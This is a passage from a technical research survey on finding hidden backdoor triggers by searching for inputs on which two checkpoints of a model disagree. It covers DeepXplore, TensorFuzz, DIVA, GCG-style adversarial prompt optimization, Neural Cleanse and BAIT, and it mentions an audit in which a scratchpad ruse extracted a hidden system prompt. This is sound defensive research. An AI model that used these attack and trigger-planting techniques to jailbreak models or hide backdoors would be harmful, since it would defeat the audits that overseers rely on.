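The gradient $g_i$ measures how fast the objective rises as each pixel value increases, and *s* is the step size. Before each step, the tool adjusts the gradient so that the image stays valid, for example with pixel values between 0 and 255. It stops when network *j* gives a different label from the others, then moves on to another image. Training a network uses almost the same calculation, but changes the weights instead of the data.

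The search is target-agnostic in that its objective doesn't specify which label network *j* should choose instead of "car". *DeepXplore* reports finding an error-exposing input in about a second on average, on an ordinary laptop, across fifteen networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. However, the networks in each comparison had different architectures, so they probably disagreed much more often than a checkpoint and its update would.

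### Does coverage help?

The neuron term in DeepXplore's objective adapts an older idea from software testing. Engineers often measure what share of a program's code their tests have run, since a test can't find a bug in code that never runs. This is called structural coverage. Neuron coverage is the equivalent for a network with a set of neurons *N* and a set of test inputs *T*:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\left|\{\,n \in N : f_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}\right|}{|N|}$$

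A neuron counts as covered once any input raises its output above the threshold *t*. DeepXplore includes this coverage term because a search that maximizes only disagreement might keep finding the same fault in different forms. A search over prompts could likewise easily return a hundred versions of one formatting change.

Neuron coverage is very easy to achieve. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that 25 randomly chosen images covered nearly all the neurons in a network that reads handwritten digits. After that, the neuron term gives the search almost no guidance unless the tester raises the threshold.

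Other researchers proposed finer measures. One divides each neuron's output range into bands and counts how many bands the tests reach. *RobOT* (2021) describes two tools, DeepHunter and ADAPT, that use such measures to guide their searches. Odena and Goodfellow object that one refinement, which checks whether each neuron has gone beyond certain bounds, still treats neurons separately and so remains easy to satisfy with a few examples.

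The 25-image result shows that neuron coverage can't distinguish a thorough set of tests from a thin one. It doesn't directly measure whether higher coverage finds more faults, but the compiler study gives some reason to doubt that it does. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's own test suite, the share of code lines covered rose only from 75.13% to 75.58%. Yet Csmith had found 79 bugs in GCC, many of which existing tests had missed. The team suspects that the bugs depended on particular paths and values, which line coverage doesn't measure. Neuron coverage could similarly miss a trigger in a language model if the trigger activates an unusual combination of neurons that ordinary prompts already activate separately.

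TensorFuzz, Odena and Goodfellow's own tool, measures many neurons together. It is a fuzzer, meaning it tests a system with randomly altered inputs. It runs each altered input through the network, records the outputs of a chosen layer, and finds the most similar set of outputs it has already recorded. If the two sets differ enough, the tool treats the network as being in a new state and keeps the input to alter again later. Small changes can therefore build up and reach states that no single change would.

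To test the fuzzer, they trained a digit classifier with 32-bit numbers, then cut its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions gave the same label to all 10,000 images in the standard test set. The fuzzer then altered some of these images, keeping every pixel within 0.4 of its original value on the network's input scale. For about 70% of the images the team tried, it found an altered version on which the two classifiers disagreed. Random search with the same number of alterations found none.

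Agreement on 10,000 ordinary images was therefore poor evidence that the two versions would agree on slightly different images. The experiment also shows that a search can succeed without a gradient. But the fuzzer kept inputs based on how new they were, not on how strongly the two versions disagreed. Odena and Goodfellow didn't compare it with a search guided directly by the disagreement.

They also tried the fuzzer on a small language model trained on Shakespeare to write one character at a time. The fuzzer and a random search each spent 24 hours editing the opening text, trying to make the model produce ten forbidden words. The fuzzer found six and random search found one. This suggests that novelty can guide a search over text too, although the experiment was not differential testing, because it used a single model and a list of words chosen in advance.

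### Searching for differences in compressed networks

Much of the later work compares a network with a compressed copy of itself, which is closer to comparing two checkpoints. *DiffChaser* (2019) presents a black-box search, which needs only the networks' outputs. Its genetic algorithm scores a population of altered inputs, keeps the best, and combines and mutates them to produce the next generation. In *DiverGet* (2022), Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues credit *DiffChaser* with exposing disagreements in networks compressed with standard tools such as Google's TensorFlow Lite and Apple's CoreML. Earlier studies had mostly used simple, hand-made compression.

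Haj Yahmed and colleagues search over combinations of natural image distortions rather than changes to individual pixels. Each candidate is a short list of distortions and their strengths. They tried genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimization, in which each candidate moves towards the best points that it and the others have found so far. On aerial and satellite images with hundreds of color bands, their tool's success rate was on average four times DiffChaser's.

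Searching over distortions leaves far fewer numbers to adjust and keeps the images realistic. The team considers a disagreement uninteresting if the image has no clear right answer. A prompt search could similarly choose among rewrites, such as changing the year or the output format. It would find the 2024 sleeper agents' trigger if changing the year was one of the options, but would miss any trigger the rewrites couldn't produce.

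Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, returned to gradients. Their method, DIVA, looks for a small alteration δ that maximizes

$$P_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x + \delta) - c \cdot P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid x + \delta)$$

where *y* is the correct label and *c* is a weight, usually 1. This is DeepXplore's disagreement objective for two networks, without the neuron term. No pixel could change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, which people generally can't see. In one example, the original network still recognized an altered picture of a pineapple, while the compressed copy labeled it a cairn (a pile of stones) with 79% confidence.

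On ordinary images, the original and compressed networks disagreed 6.3% to 8.1% of the time, depending on the architecture. DIVA made the compressed network wrong while leaving the original right on 92.3% to 97% of the attacked images. A standard attack on the compressed network alone did this on only 30.2% to 50.9%. It caused errors in the compressed network slightly more often than DIVA did, but it often caused errors in the original too.

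*DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) cites an even lower figure from earlier work on handwritten digits, in which only 18 of 10,000 images designed to fool a single network exposed a difference between models. The two results involve different attacks and datasets, so they aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that the search should target differences directly. By the same logic, a jailbreak search run only on an updated checkpoint would probably find many prompts that also jailbreak the reference.

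DiffGAN searches with an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. A genetic algorithm adjusts the numbers, favoring pictures that make two classifiers disagree and that differ from those already found. Because DiffGAN doesn't alter existing images, it can produce pictures unlike any in the test set. Across eight pairs of networks, it found on average four times as many disagreements as a leading alternative with the same budget.

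These results probably overstate how well similar searches would find a hidden trigger. Compression shifts nearly every output a little, which is enough to change the label when two labels are nearly tied. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, compared networks with compressed copies on images and movie reviews. On the inputs where the versions disagreed, the two most likely labels tended to be close in probability. Retraining on these inputs didn't reduce the total number of disagreements, because new ones appeared elsewhere.

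A search for such differences rarely needs to change an image much, since small changes can leave a model undecided about most images. Hao and colleagues also tested DIVA on a network trained to resist small changes, and its success rate fell to 12.8% with *c* set to 5, though it was somewhat higher at the best setting. A planted backdoor doesn't affect a model's behavior on most inputs, so an ordinary input may not show which direction to search in.

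### The Evil Twin game

In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), a team trained pairs of models, one normal and one with a hidden flaw. A team of auditors then had to work out which was which, sometimes with hints.

In the first round, the models sorted small photographs into ten classes. When a photograph had a small red triangle in the top-left corner, the altered model labeled it "truck" about 90% of the time. On normal photographs, the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.4 percentage points on average.

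The auditors' best method used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient. They used it to push photographs towards other labels and measured how easily each model's answer changed. They guessed that the answers of the model with the backdoor would change more easily. This identified the altered model in 82% of 50 pairs, compared with 50% by chance. After a hint that trucks were overrepresented in the altered model's training data, the auditors considered only changes towards "truck" and were right every time.

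Their other methods did worse. One that added random noise to the photographs and measured how accuracy fell was right 58% of the time. Another, which searched inside each network for the disturbances that had the largest effect on its output, was right 43% of the time.

Even when FGSM identified the right model, it never recovered the red triangle. A little calculus suggests why. If *S* is the score that the attack tries to raise and $g_i$ is its gradient at pixel value *i*, then for small changes

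$$S(x + \delta) \approx S(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

If no value may change by more than ε, the largest possible gain is

$$\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

Each photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large effect. These changes look like faint noise spread over the whole picture. The triangle, by contrast, is a large change to a few pixels in one corner, and a gradient computed on a photograph without the triangle describes only the effect of small changes.

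The auditors also measured each model's weakness separately instead of searching for photographs on which the two disagreed. The models in each pair were trained separately from scratch, so neither was an update of the other. The 82% figure is therefore good evidence that gradients can help pick out an altered image model, but it is little evidence about whether a search for maximum divergence would find the trigger.

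Few of these methods carried over when the teams moved on to language models. In one round, the altered model claimed that incurable diseases had cures. The auditors didn't count any of their strategies as successful, although asking for stories about cancer patients, as a hint suggested, produced suspiciously happy endings. In another, the altered model promoted Tide, a laundry detergent. The auditors used gradients to trace differences between the models' outputs back to the input text, but the results were too noisy to help. They made more progress by chatting with the model about topics a hint suggested.

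The auditors used different methods in the language-model rounds where they succeeded. One model had a hidden system prompt containing a user's personal details, and the auditors asked it to plan its answer in a supposedly private scratchpad. One of ten replies revealed the full prompt. In the last round, the first team had tried to remove a model's knowledge of Harry Potter. The auditors discovered this by comparing the probabilities the two models assigned to various book titles, but only after they received a strong hint about what to look for.

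Balappanawar and colleagues had little time and computing power and tested only a few language models, so a longer effort might do better. Still, the image methods are hard to transfer to language models.

### What changes with text

An image classifier has a fixed set of labels. With ten labels, an auditor can try pushing photographs towards each one in turn, and the hint about trucks reduced those ten options to one. A language model has far too many possible replies to try one by one. Two models can also word the same answer differently, so a tester can't count every difference as a disagreement the way DeepXplore does.

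Small changes to an image also don't change the right answer. A pineapple with slightly altered pixels is still a pineapple, so the tester can use the original label to see which network is wrong. But changing one word of a prompt can change what counts as a good reply. "Is it safe to mix these two cleaners?" and "Is it safe to store these two cleaners?" may need opposite answers, so the tester can't use the reply to one to judge the other and has to rely on the reference checkpoint for every new prompt.

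The most basic difference is that pixel values are nearly continuous, while tokens are discrete. A search can make a pixel slightly brighter, check whether the disagreement has grown, and continue in the same direction. It can't change a token such as "fishing" slightly to increase the divergence. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a tester can compute a gradient for those numbers. But a step along that gradient almost always ends at a point that matches no token in the vocabulary, so a prompt search has to use the gradient to choose among real tokens.

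## How can gradients guide a search over text?

A search over real text can only swap one token for another, and Golan and colleagues point out that people notice any changed word or character. We can write each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's entry and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. A language model uses this vector to look up the token's embedding.

The gradient gives the direction in which to move a token's embedding to raise the score. A search can rank the real tokens by how far they lie in that direction. The ranking is only an estimate, because the gradient describes the effect of small changes to the embedding and replacing a token usually makes a large one.

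### From HotFlip to GCG

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a software library that collects more than 15 of these search methods, trace the idea to HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018. HotFlip used gradients to decide which token to change and what to change it to. A year later, Wallace and colleagues searched for "universal triggers", single strings that have the same effect on many inputs. (In that work, a trigger is a string found by optimization, and nobody need have planted it.)

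*Distribution Prompting* (2025) uses a rule from Wallace and colleagues to find prompts that produce a chosen next-token distribution. It goes through the prompt from left to right and replaces each token with

$$\arg\min_{v}\; (e_v - e_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i} L$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token, $e_v$ is the embedding of a possible replacement, and *L* is the loss, the number that the search tries to reduce. The product estimates how much the replacement would change the loss.

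AutoPrompt (Shin et al., 2020) works on one position at a time, using the estimate to shortlist tokens and then testing each of them exactly. GCG, introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Zou et al., 2023), considers replacements at every position in each step, which Zou and colleagues found made an important practical difference. Many variants have followed, but Ben-Tov and Sharif note that researchers tested them under different conditions, so it is hard to tell which is best.

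### One step with two checkpoints

GCG normally minimizes a loss on one model. To search for disagreement, we maximize the divergence *D* between two checkpoints instead. One step goes as follows:

1. Run both checkpoints on the current prompt and compute *D*.
2. Compute the gradient of *D* with respect to the one-hot vectors, through each checkpoint separately, and add the two results.
3. Use the sum to estimate how much each possible replacement would change *D*.
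4. Keep the *k* most promising replacements at each position.
5. Build a random batch of new prompts, each with one replacement from these shortlists, and compute the exact *D* for every prompt in the batch.
6. Continue from the prompt with the highest exact score.

The gradient in the second step, for position *i*, is

$$g_i = E_{\text{upd}}\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial e_i^{\text{upd}}} + E_{\text{ref}}\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial e_i^{\text{ref}}}$$

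where each *E* is a checkpoint's table of embeddings, with one row per token. The two tables may differ, because the update may have changed the embeddings along with the other weights. The choice of token is the one thing the checkpoints are sure to share, so the gradient has to go back that far. The estimated effect of replacing token *u* with token *v* is then $g_i[v] - g_i[u]$.

### A worked example

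Suppose the prompt is "Is red paint safe?", the search may change only the color, and the models can answer only "Yes" or "No". Each color's embedding is a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*), the same in both checkpoints. The gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No" is

$$r = a \quad \text{(reference)}, \qquad u = a + 3b - b^2 \quad \text{(update)}$$

A gap of *r* gives "Yes" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-r})$. The first number in an embedding, *a*, affects both checkpoints equally, and the second, *b*, affects only the updated one. Red has the embedding (−1, 0.5), so the probability of "Yes" is *q* = 0.27 under the reference and *p* = 0.56 under the updated checkpoint. The reverse KL divergence is 0.19 nats.

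Its gradient is *p*(1 − *p*)(*u* − *r*), or 0.308, with respect to the updated checkpoint's gap, and *q* − *p*, or −0.293, with respect to the reference's gap. Both are zero if the checkpoints agree exactly, so the search needs some disagreement to start from. Raising *a* moves both gaps, and the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a gradient of 0.014 with respect to *a*. Raising *b* moves only the updated checkpoint's gap, which rises twice as fast as *b* at this point, so the gradient with respect to *b* is 0.615. If we had used only the updated checkpoint's gradient, *a* would have looked half as useful as *b*, even though raising *a* has almost no effect.

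| Replacement | (*a*, *b*) | Estimated change | Exact change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | (−1, 3) | +1.54 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Gold | (−1, 1.5) | +0.62 | +0.37 | 0.56 |
| Green | (−2, 1) | +0.29 | +0.24 | 0.43 |
| Blue | (1, 0.5) | +0.03 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Black | (2, −2) | −1.50 | +1.93 | 2.12 |

With *k* = 2, the shortlist is white and gold. White has by far the best estimate, but the two checkpoints agree perfectly about white paint, because the effect of *b* rises at first and returns to zero by the time *b* reaches 3. The exact test shows that the estimate for white is wrong, and the search moves to gold.

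The estimate is also wrong about black, which ranks last and so never reaches the shortlist for exact testing. Yet the reference checkpoint labels black paint safe 88% of the time, and the updated checkpoint almost never does. The next step, from gold, misses black too, because only green has a positive estimate, and green scores lower than gold. GCG as published would still move to green, since it takes the best prompt in the batch without comparing it with the current one. A tester should therefore save the best prompt seen so far and restart from other colors.

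### What changes with two models

Both checkpoints need the same input tokens. Versions of one model normally share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Golan and colleagues compared unrelated models, so they needed a common list of 29,157 words. The search should leave out any tokens that an update has added. It should also convert each candidate to text and back to tokens before scoring it, because a user can only type text, and "fish" followed by "ing" may come back as the single token "fishing".

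Adding the second model roughly doubles the time per step. Wang and colleagues, who searched for differences between two numerical precisions of the same model, timed a step at 5.31 seconds with one copy on one GPU and 9.97 seconds with two copies on two GPUs. At the slower speed, 500 steps take about 83 minutes, and a hundred restarts would take nearly six days.

When scoring whole replies, it is better to sample a few replies from the current prompt and score every candidate prompt in the batch on those same replies. Replies depend on the prompt, but sampling a new one for each candidate would be slow, and a candidate might win only because of a lucky sample.

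In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) did something similar with a single model. They sampled 100 replies to an ordinary prompt, then used GCG to find a different prompt that made those replies as likely as possible. This amounts to minimizing the KL divergence between the distributions of replies to the two prompts. They could use the same 100 replies throughout the search because the original prompt never changed.

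The search keeps changing the prompt that produced the saved replies. After a few replacements, the updated checkpoint may no longer write anything like those replies, and the search could then raise the divergence on text that neither checkpoint would produce. The tester should therefore sample new replies every few steps, expecting the score to drop sometimes, and use only scores on fresh replies in the final ranking. Scoring only the first token avoids this problem but misses changes later in the reply.

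The tester must also decide whether to optimize a separate prompt for each case or a single string *t* that works on many prompts:

$$\max_{t} \; \sum_{j=1}^{N} D(p_j \oplus t)$$

Here $p_1$ to $p_N$ are ordinary prompts and ⊕ means joining the two texts. A shared string suits a password-like trigger that works whatever the user asks. It suits the 2024 sleeper agents less well, since the year mattered only when the prompt asked for code. If a tenth of the prompts ask for code, the right year raises the average by only a tenth of its effect on those prompts. The basketball model reacted to its trigger code only at the start of a message, so a search that adds text only at the end could try the exact code without producing any effect.

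Some evidence favors changing only part of the prompt. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses GCG to find prompts on which a base model gives one token only slightly more probability than another. The paper uses these prompts to recognize models derived from the base model, and finds that optimizing a suffix after a fixed instruction works better than optimizing the whole prompt.

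### Is the gradient worth the trouble?

Without gradients, a search could try replacements at random or test all of them. In the paint example, testing all five colors would have found black immediately. Testing every option is practical for a single token even in a real model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten reward models, which score replies and help developers train chat models. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary, up to about 256,000, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For longer answers they switched to GCG, because the number of combinations grows too fast to test them all. Even changing one token at a time, a 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 32,000 has 640,000 possible replacements, and each would have to go through both checkpoints.

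Random search works well when the targets are common. Chauvin and colleagues tried 20,000 short random prompts per model and, without using gradients, found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs, or 0.5% to 6% of the prompts.

Wang and colleagues had a harder target, since each copy had to give its own prewritten answer. Within 200 steps, GCG with gradients from both copies succeeded on 72% of 50 test prompts for one model and 68% for another. Using gradients from only one copy lowered these rates to 50% and 8%. A genetic algorithm reached 8% and 0%, and random search 2% and 0%. The drop from two gradients to one is the best evidence that adding them helps. But the prewritten answers gave the search a clear goal at every step, which a target-agnostic search lacks.

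Another comparison suggests the gradient may be less essential. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one language model descends from another. It asks a model to choose a random letter or other token, then searches for a prefix that makes that model, but not an unrelated one, favor a particular choice. One version shortlists tokens with the first model's gradient and keeps the prefix with the largest difference in the choice's probability between the two models. The other replaces words at random and keeps the best result.

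They then tested whether the prefixes still worked on fine-tuned copies of the first model. With access to the output probabilities, random replacement gave stronger statistical evidence of descent for five of the nine copies and gradients did for three, with one tie. These figures measure how well the prefixes carried over to the copies, which isn't quite the same as how well each search did. Still, they suggest that a tester should try random replacement with an equal budget before crediting the gradient for a search's success.

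GCG can also miss much better prompts when the search space is small. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences with known statistics, then searched for prompts that would make the models produce particular patterns. A method that used those statistics clearly beat GCG in some tests, including one with prompts only six tokens long. GCG did as well or better in others. The method doesn't carry over directly to large chat models, because nobody has a comparable description of their training data.

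### Searching between the tokens

The search can also optimize the embeddings directly, as if they were pixels, without requiring them to match anything in the vocabulary. The result is called a soft prompt. In the paint example, climbing smoothly from red ends near (−1.5, 1.5), with a score of 0.59, but no color has that embedding. The nearest color is gold, which scores 0.56, and the climb never gets near black.

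*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) uses soft prompts to estimate the best score that any real text could achieve. A soft prompt can use any embedding vectors, including those of real tokens, so the best soft prompt must score at least as high as the best text of the same length. But the gap can be large, and if a soft prompt matches no real text, no user can enter it by typing, so no user can cause the disagreement at that point.

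One remedy is to convert the embeddings back into tokens during the search. At each step, a method called PEZ finds the real tokens nearest to the soft prompt, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the soft prompt.

*DriftScope* searches for prompts on which two versions of an image generator differ, without a target chosen in advance. A separate language model fills the blank in a sentence such as "A photo of a ___", and the search adjusts a soft prompt given to that model, so the blank always receives a real token. The score is the difference between the two generators' attention maps, which link each word to parts of the picture. Its gradient passes back through both generators, whose weights stay fixed, to the soft prompt.

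DriftScope ran 500 searches for each change it examined and kept the five words that came up most often. One image generator had been trained to stop producing nudity. For that generator, the search returned words such as "body", "goddess" and "woman". Images for these words had changed much more than images for words chosen to minimize the score (0.33 versus 0.14 on a standard measure of visual difference).

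The method was less convincing for a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, after training on photographs of a dog. The search returned "bible", "dragon" and "devil", but the high-scoring words got 0.54 on the same measure and the low-scoring words got 0.53, so the search had hardly separated them. A high score inside the models did not reliably predict a visible change in the output. The experiment also had no known changes planted in the model, so the results can't show how many the search missed.

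### Sentences that divide two language models

The closest precedent in language is Golan and colleagues' work on controversial sentences. They started from a natural eight-word sentence *n* and looked for a sentence *s* that solved

$$\min_{s}\; \log p_{\text{reject}}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \log p_{\text{accept}}(s) \ge \log p_{\text{accept}}(n)$$

The search changed a sentence to make it as unlikely as possible under one model while keeping it at least as likely as the original under the other. In one case, "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". The language model GPT-2 rated the new sentence much less likely than the original, but the other model, ELECTRA, did not. A second search then started from the same sentence with the models' roles swapped.

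The search changed one word at a time and stopped after eight failed attempts in a row. For the fastest models, it tested all 29,157 possible replacements. For the slowest, it used a simple regression to estimate the effect of each word, then tested the most promising ones exactly. GCG also estimates first and then tests exactly, but it uses the gradient instead of a regression.

A hundred people then judged which sentence in each pair they were more likely to encounter. The nine models predicted these judgments about equally well on randomly chosen pairs of natural sentences, but their accuracy differed clearly on natural pairs chosen because two models disagreed about them. The differences were even larger on the rewritten sentences, where the three weakest models did much worse than guessing. Searching only existing text had therefore understated how much the models differed.

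A smaller experiment took three models and compared two copies of each that calculated a sentence's probability in different ways. With 40 sentence pairs per model, human judgments clearly favored one of the calculations. This is close to comparing two checkpoints, although the difference affected sentences in general and didn't depend on a trigger.

The results depended heavily on the starting sentence. The team ran 100 searches for each pair of models and kept the ten best sets of sentences, spread across likely and unlikely starting sentences. Starting sentences that were less likely than average usually led to stronger disagreements. Someone comparing checkpoints should probably start from many different prompts, including some unlikely ones.

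The main difference is that Golan and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to sentences, whereas a checkpoint search compares the models' replies to prompts. Two checkpoints can assign a prompt the same probability and still reply to it differently.

### Why the results are often gibberish

In one search, Melamed and colleagues used the original prompt "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4 saw the model's replies and guessed that the prompt was "What leads to the creation of new stars?" GCG started from that guess and produced a string of word fragments and foreign characters that ended in "of stars efect". The string had a KL divergence of 4.4 from the original prompt, compared with 16.3 for GPT-4's guess. Over 100 prompts, the optimized version beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time.

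The search can produce unreadable text because the score doesn't reward readability, and meaningless strings of tokens vastly outnumber sentences. Changing one token at a time makes this worse, because turning one good sentence into another usually takes several changes, and the steps in between may score badly. Replacing a word with an odd fragment, however, can raise the score immediately.

The fragments affect how well the prompts work. When Melamed and colleagues replaced random tokens, the optimized prompts got worse by more than the natural ones did. Many of the prompts, which were optimized on an open model called Vicuna, also worked on other models. Google's Gemini Pro gave a fully faithful answer to 75 of 100, and Claude 3 Haiku to 36. Unreadable strings can therefore carry meaning across several models.

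Prompts found with gradients can also be peculiar to one model, and ordinary training may change how that model reacts to them. Results from Chen and colleagues, who used gradient-based prefixes to test whether fine-tuned models descended from a Llama model, suggest this. When the model had been fine-tuned on math problems, the test gave a *p*-value (the probability of results at least this strong if the models were unrelated) of about 10⁻²³⁹. When it had been fine-tuned on general instructions instead, the *p*-value was about 10⁻⁴, which is much weaker evidence. Many of the prefixes had apparently lost their effect, although nobody had planted any hidden behavior in the model. So when two checkpoints disagree on a strange prompt, the disagreement could easily be a side effect of harmless training.

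The replies are therefore usually more informative than the prompt. If the updated checkpoint responds to gibberish with vulnerable code, the tester has learned something important without understanding the prompt. Prompt fragments that recur across independent searches are also worth trying in ordinary sentences.

A second language model can help find a readable version. It could read the replies, as GPT-4 did, and suggest natural prompts that might have produced them. The tester would then run those prompts through both checkpoints. Akar tried rewriting during the search. He was searching for a suffix that would make a model answer in German, and partway through he had another model turn the unreadable suffix into fluent text before the search continued.

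A fluency penalty is meant to keep the search's results readable, but in Melamed and colleagues' tests, unrestricted GCG beat a version with this penalty 70% of the time. Limiting GCG to common English tokens did not worsen the score, so that may be the better restriction to try first, unless the tester suspects a trigger made of rare tokens.

### Has anyone run this search?

Researchers also use optimized text for purposes other than attacks. Christian and colleagues used GCG and found that reward models differed greatly in what they scored highly, even when they came from the same developer. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) adds optimized suffixes to documents so that a model answers from the document instead of from memory.

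*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) comes closer to comparing checkpoints. It searches for the system prompt that makes the original model best fit a set of fine-tuning data. Another model then reads that prompt and predicts five ways fine-tuning on the data might change the original model's behavior. The method describes the update in words, but the search requires the fine-tuning data.

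No published study seems to have used GCG to maximize the divergence between two checkpoints of one language model without a preset answer. The method is assembled from parts that different teams have tested separately:

| Work | What it compared | What it optimized | Gradients through both models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golan and colleagues | Two language models | Opposite judgments of a sentence's probability | No |
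| Melamed and colleagues | Two prompts on one language model | Lowest KL divergence between replies | Only one model |
| Chen and colleagues | Two unrelated language models | Difference in the probability of a chosen token | No, only one |
| Wang and colleagues | One language model at two precisions | Two prewritten answers | Yes |
| *DriftScope* | An image generator before and after further training | Difference between attention maps | Yes |

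Wang and colleagues' experiment needs the fewest changes to provide the missing search. A divergence would replace the two prewritten answers, and the code for handling two copies could stay much the same. This may make the search harder, though, because the prewritten answers also restricted which disagreements counted. Without them, the search could easily converge on formatting differences, which accounted for most of the high-KL disagreements that Kempf and colleagues found.

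## What does backdoor scanning offer when neither trigger nor behavior is known?

Backdoor scanners usually examine a suspect model without a vetted copy to compare it against, so they must rely on other signs of a hidden trigger. Their main technique is trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger by optimization.

### One search per label

Suppose an attacker has trained a traffic-sign classifier to answer "speed limit" whenever a small white square appears in the corner of the picture. Changing a few pixels is then enough to make it label any sign a speed limit, whereas a clean classifier would require large changes to the picture. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to test for backdoors. For each label, it finds the smallest change that makes the classifier assign that label to every image, then checks whether one label needs a far smaller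 change than the others.

The change consists of a pattern of colors, Δ, and a mask, *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel (0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it):

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

For a possible target label *y*, the tool solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} \text{loss}\big(y, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i} |m_i|$$

The first sum is small when the classifier *f* gives the altered images the label *y*, and the second is the size of the mask. The tool adjusts λ during optimization so that *f* still labels more than 99% of the altered images as *y*. Pixels and masks are continuous, so the tool can optimize them by gradient descent.

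The tool then scores each label by taking the distance between its mask size and the median mask size, and dividing it by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. It flags any label that scores above 2 and has a mask smaller than the median. If the masks for seven labels cover 12, 60, 64, 66, 67, 70 and 73 pixels, the median is 66 and the median distance is 4, so the 12-pixel label scores about 9. No other label scores above 1.2. The test needs no clean model because it compares each label with the others in the same model.

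Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off a backdoor, which need not be the one the attacker chose. When Wang and colleagues tested their trigger inversion tool, all six poisoned models had a label that scored above 3, while the matching clean models all stayed below 2. The tool also flagged some labels the attacker hadn't targeted, including 23 in one face-recognition model. The recovered triggers worked at least as well as the planted ones but didn't always look like them. In another face-recognition model, the planted square covered about 3,500 pixels, and the tool found a trigger of about 310 pixels elsewhere in the picture.

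### Free text has too many targets

The search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours for a model that recognized 1,283 people. A language model has no such list of labels. *BAIT* gives the example of a planted reply seven tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000⁷ possible replies, or about 3 × 10³¹. Checking a billion of them per second would take about a quadrillion years, and each check would require a search for a trigger.

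Shen and colleagues tried to avoid the loop by searching for the trigger and the target together. The right trigger should make the model give the same reply to every prompt, so they adjusted a candidate trigger to reduce the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions on different prompts. After 100 steps, they took the most likely token as the first word of the target, added it to each prompt and started on the next token. The search for each new token also had to preserve the tokens already found.

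They tested this on a Llama 2 model with a known trigger and target. After 1,000 steps, four optimizers, including GCG, ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. Across a larger set of models, five methods of this kind averaged an AUC of 0.61, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Identical replies are also a doubtful sign of a backdoor. Adding "Reply only with the word yes" to every prompt would make a clean model's replies identical too. A reference checkpoint would remove this false alarm, because both checkpoints would obey the instruction and the divergence between them would stay low. We could then look for the shortest string *t* that drives the two checkpoints apart on many ordinary prompts:

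$$\min_{t}\; |t| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} D(p_j \oplus t) \ge c$$

Here |*t*| is the number of tokens in the string and *c* is a chosen level of divergence. The formula contains no target, so the scan doesn't need to loop over possible targets. The formula also covers behaviors with no fixed wording, such as writing insecure code.

This search has two drawbacks. Neural Cleanse compares each label with the others, but this search produces a single result, so the tester needs a control checkpoint, trained on trusted data, for comparison. Removing the loop over targets also doesn't reduce the number of possible triggers, which is still about 3 × 10²² for five-token strings.

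### Recovering the reply instead of the trigger

BAIT, a scanner that Shen and colleagues later built, searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. It can do this because a model trained to give a fixed reply to a trigger also learns to connect each word of that reply to the next. If we start the model's response to an ordinary prompt with the first word of the planted reply, the rest tends to follow even without the trigger.

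Let *Q(i)* be the average probability that the model gives to the *i*-th token of the planted reply, after an ordinary prompt and the reply's first *i* − 1 tokens. Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound:

$$Q(i) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2i/n}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(i-1)/n} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/n}}{|V|-1}}$$

In this formula, ε is the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned, *n* is the length of the planted reply, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The model gives the planted reply probability α when the trigger is present, and gives the correct reply to a clean example probability β.

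The second term in the denominator represents clean examples that continue the same way. It is tiny because the derivation assumes that the planted reply appears only in the poisoned data. With 1% of the data poisoned, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and a ten-token reply, the second term is at most a few millionths and the first is close to 0.01. The bound is then at least 0.78 for every token after the first. It stays high even with little poisoned data because almost nothing else in the training data begins with the same words as the planted reply.

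BAIT therefore has to guess only the first token. It adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of 20 ordinary prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts. It then picks the most likely next token and repeats. The average probability of the tokens in the resulting text is its Q-score, and a high score suggests a planted reply. This takes tens of thousands of short searches instead of 3 × 10³¹ long ones.

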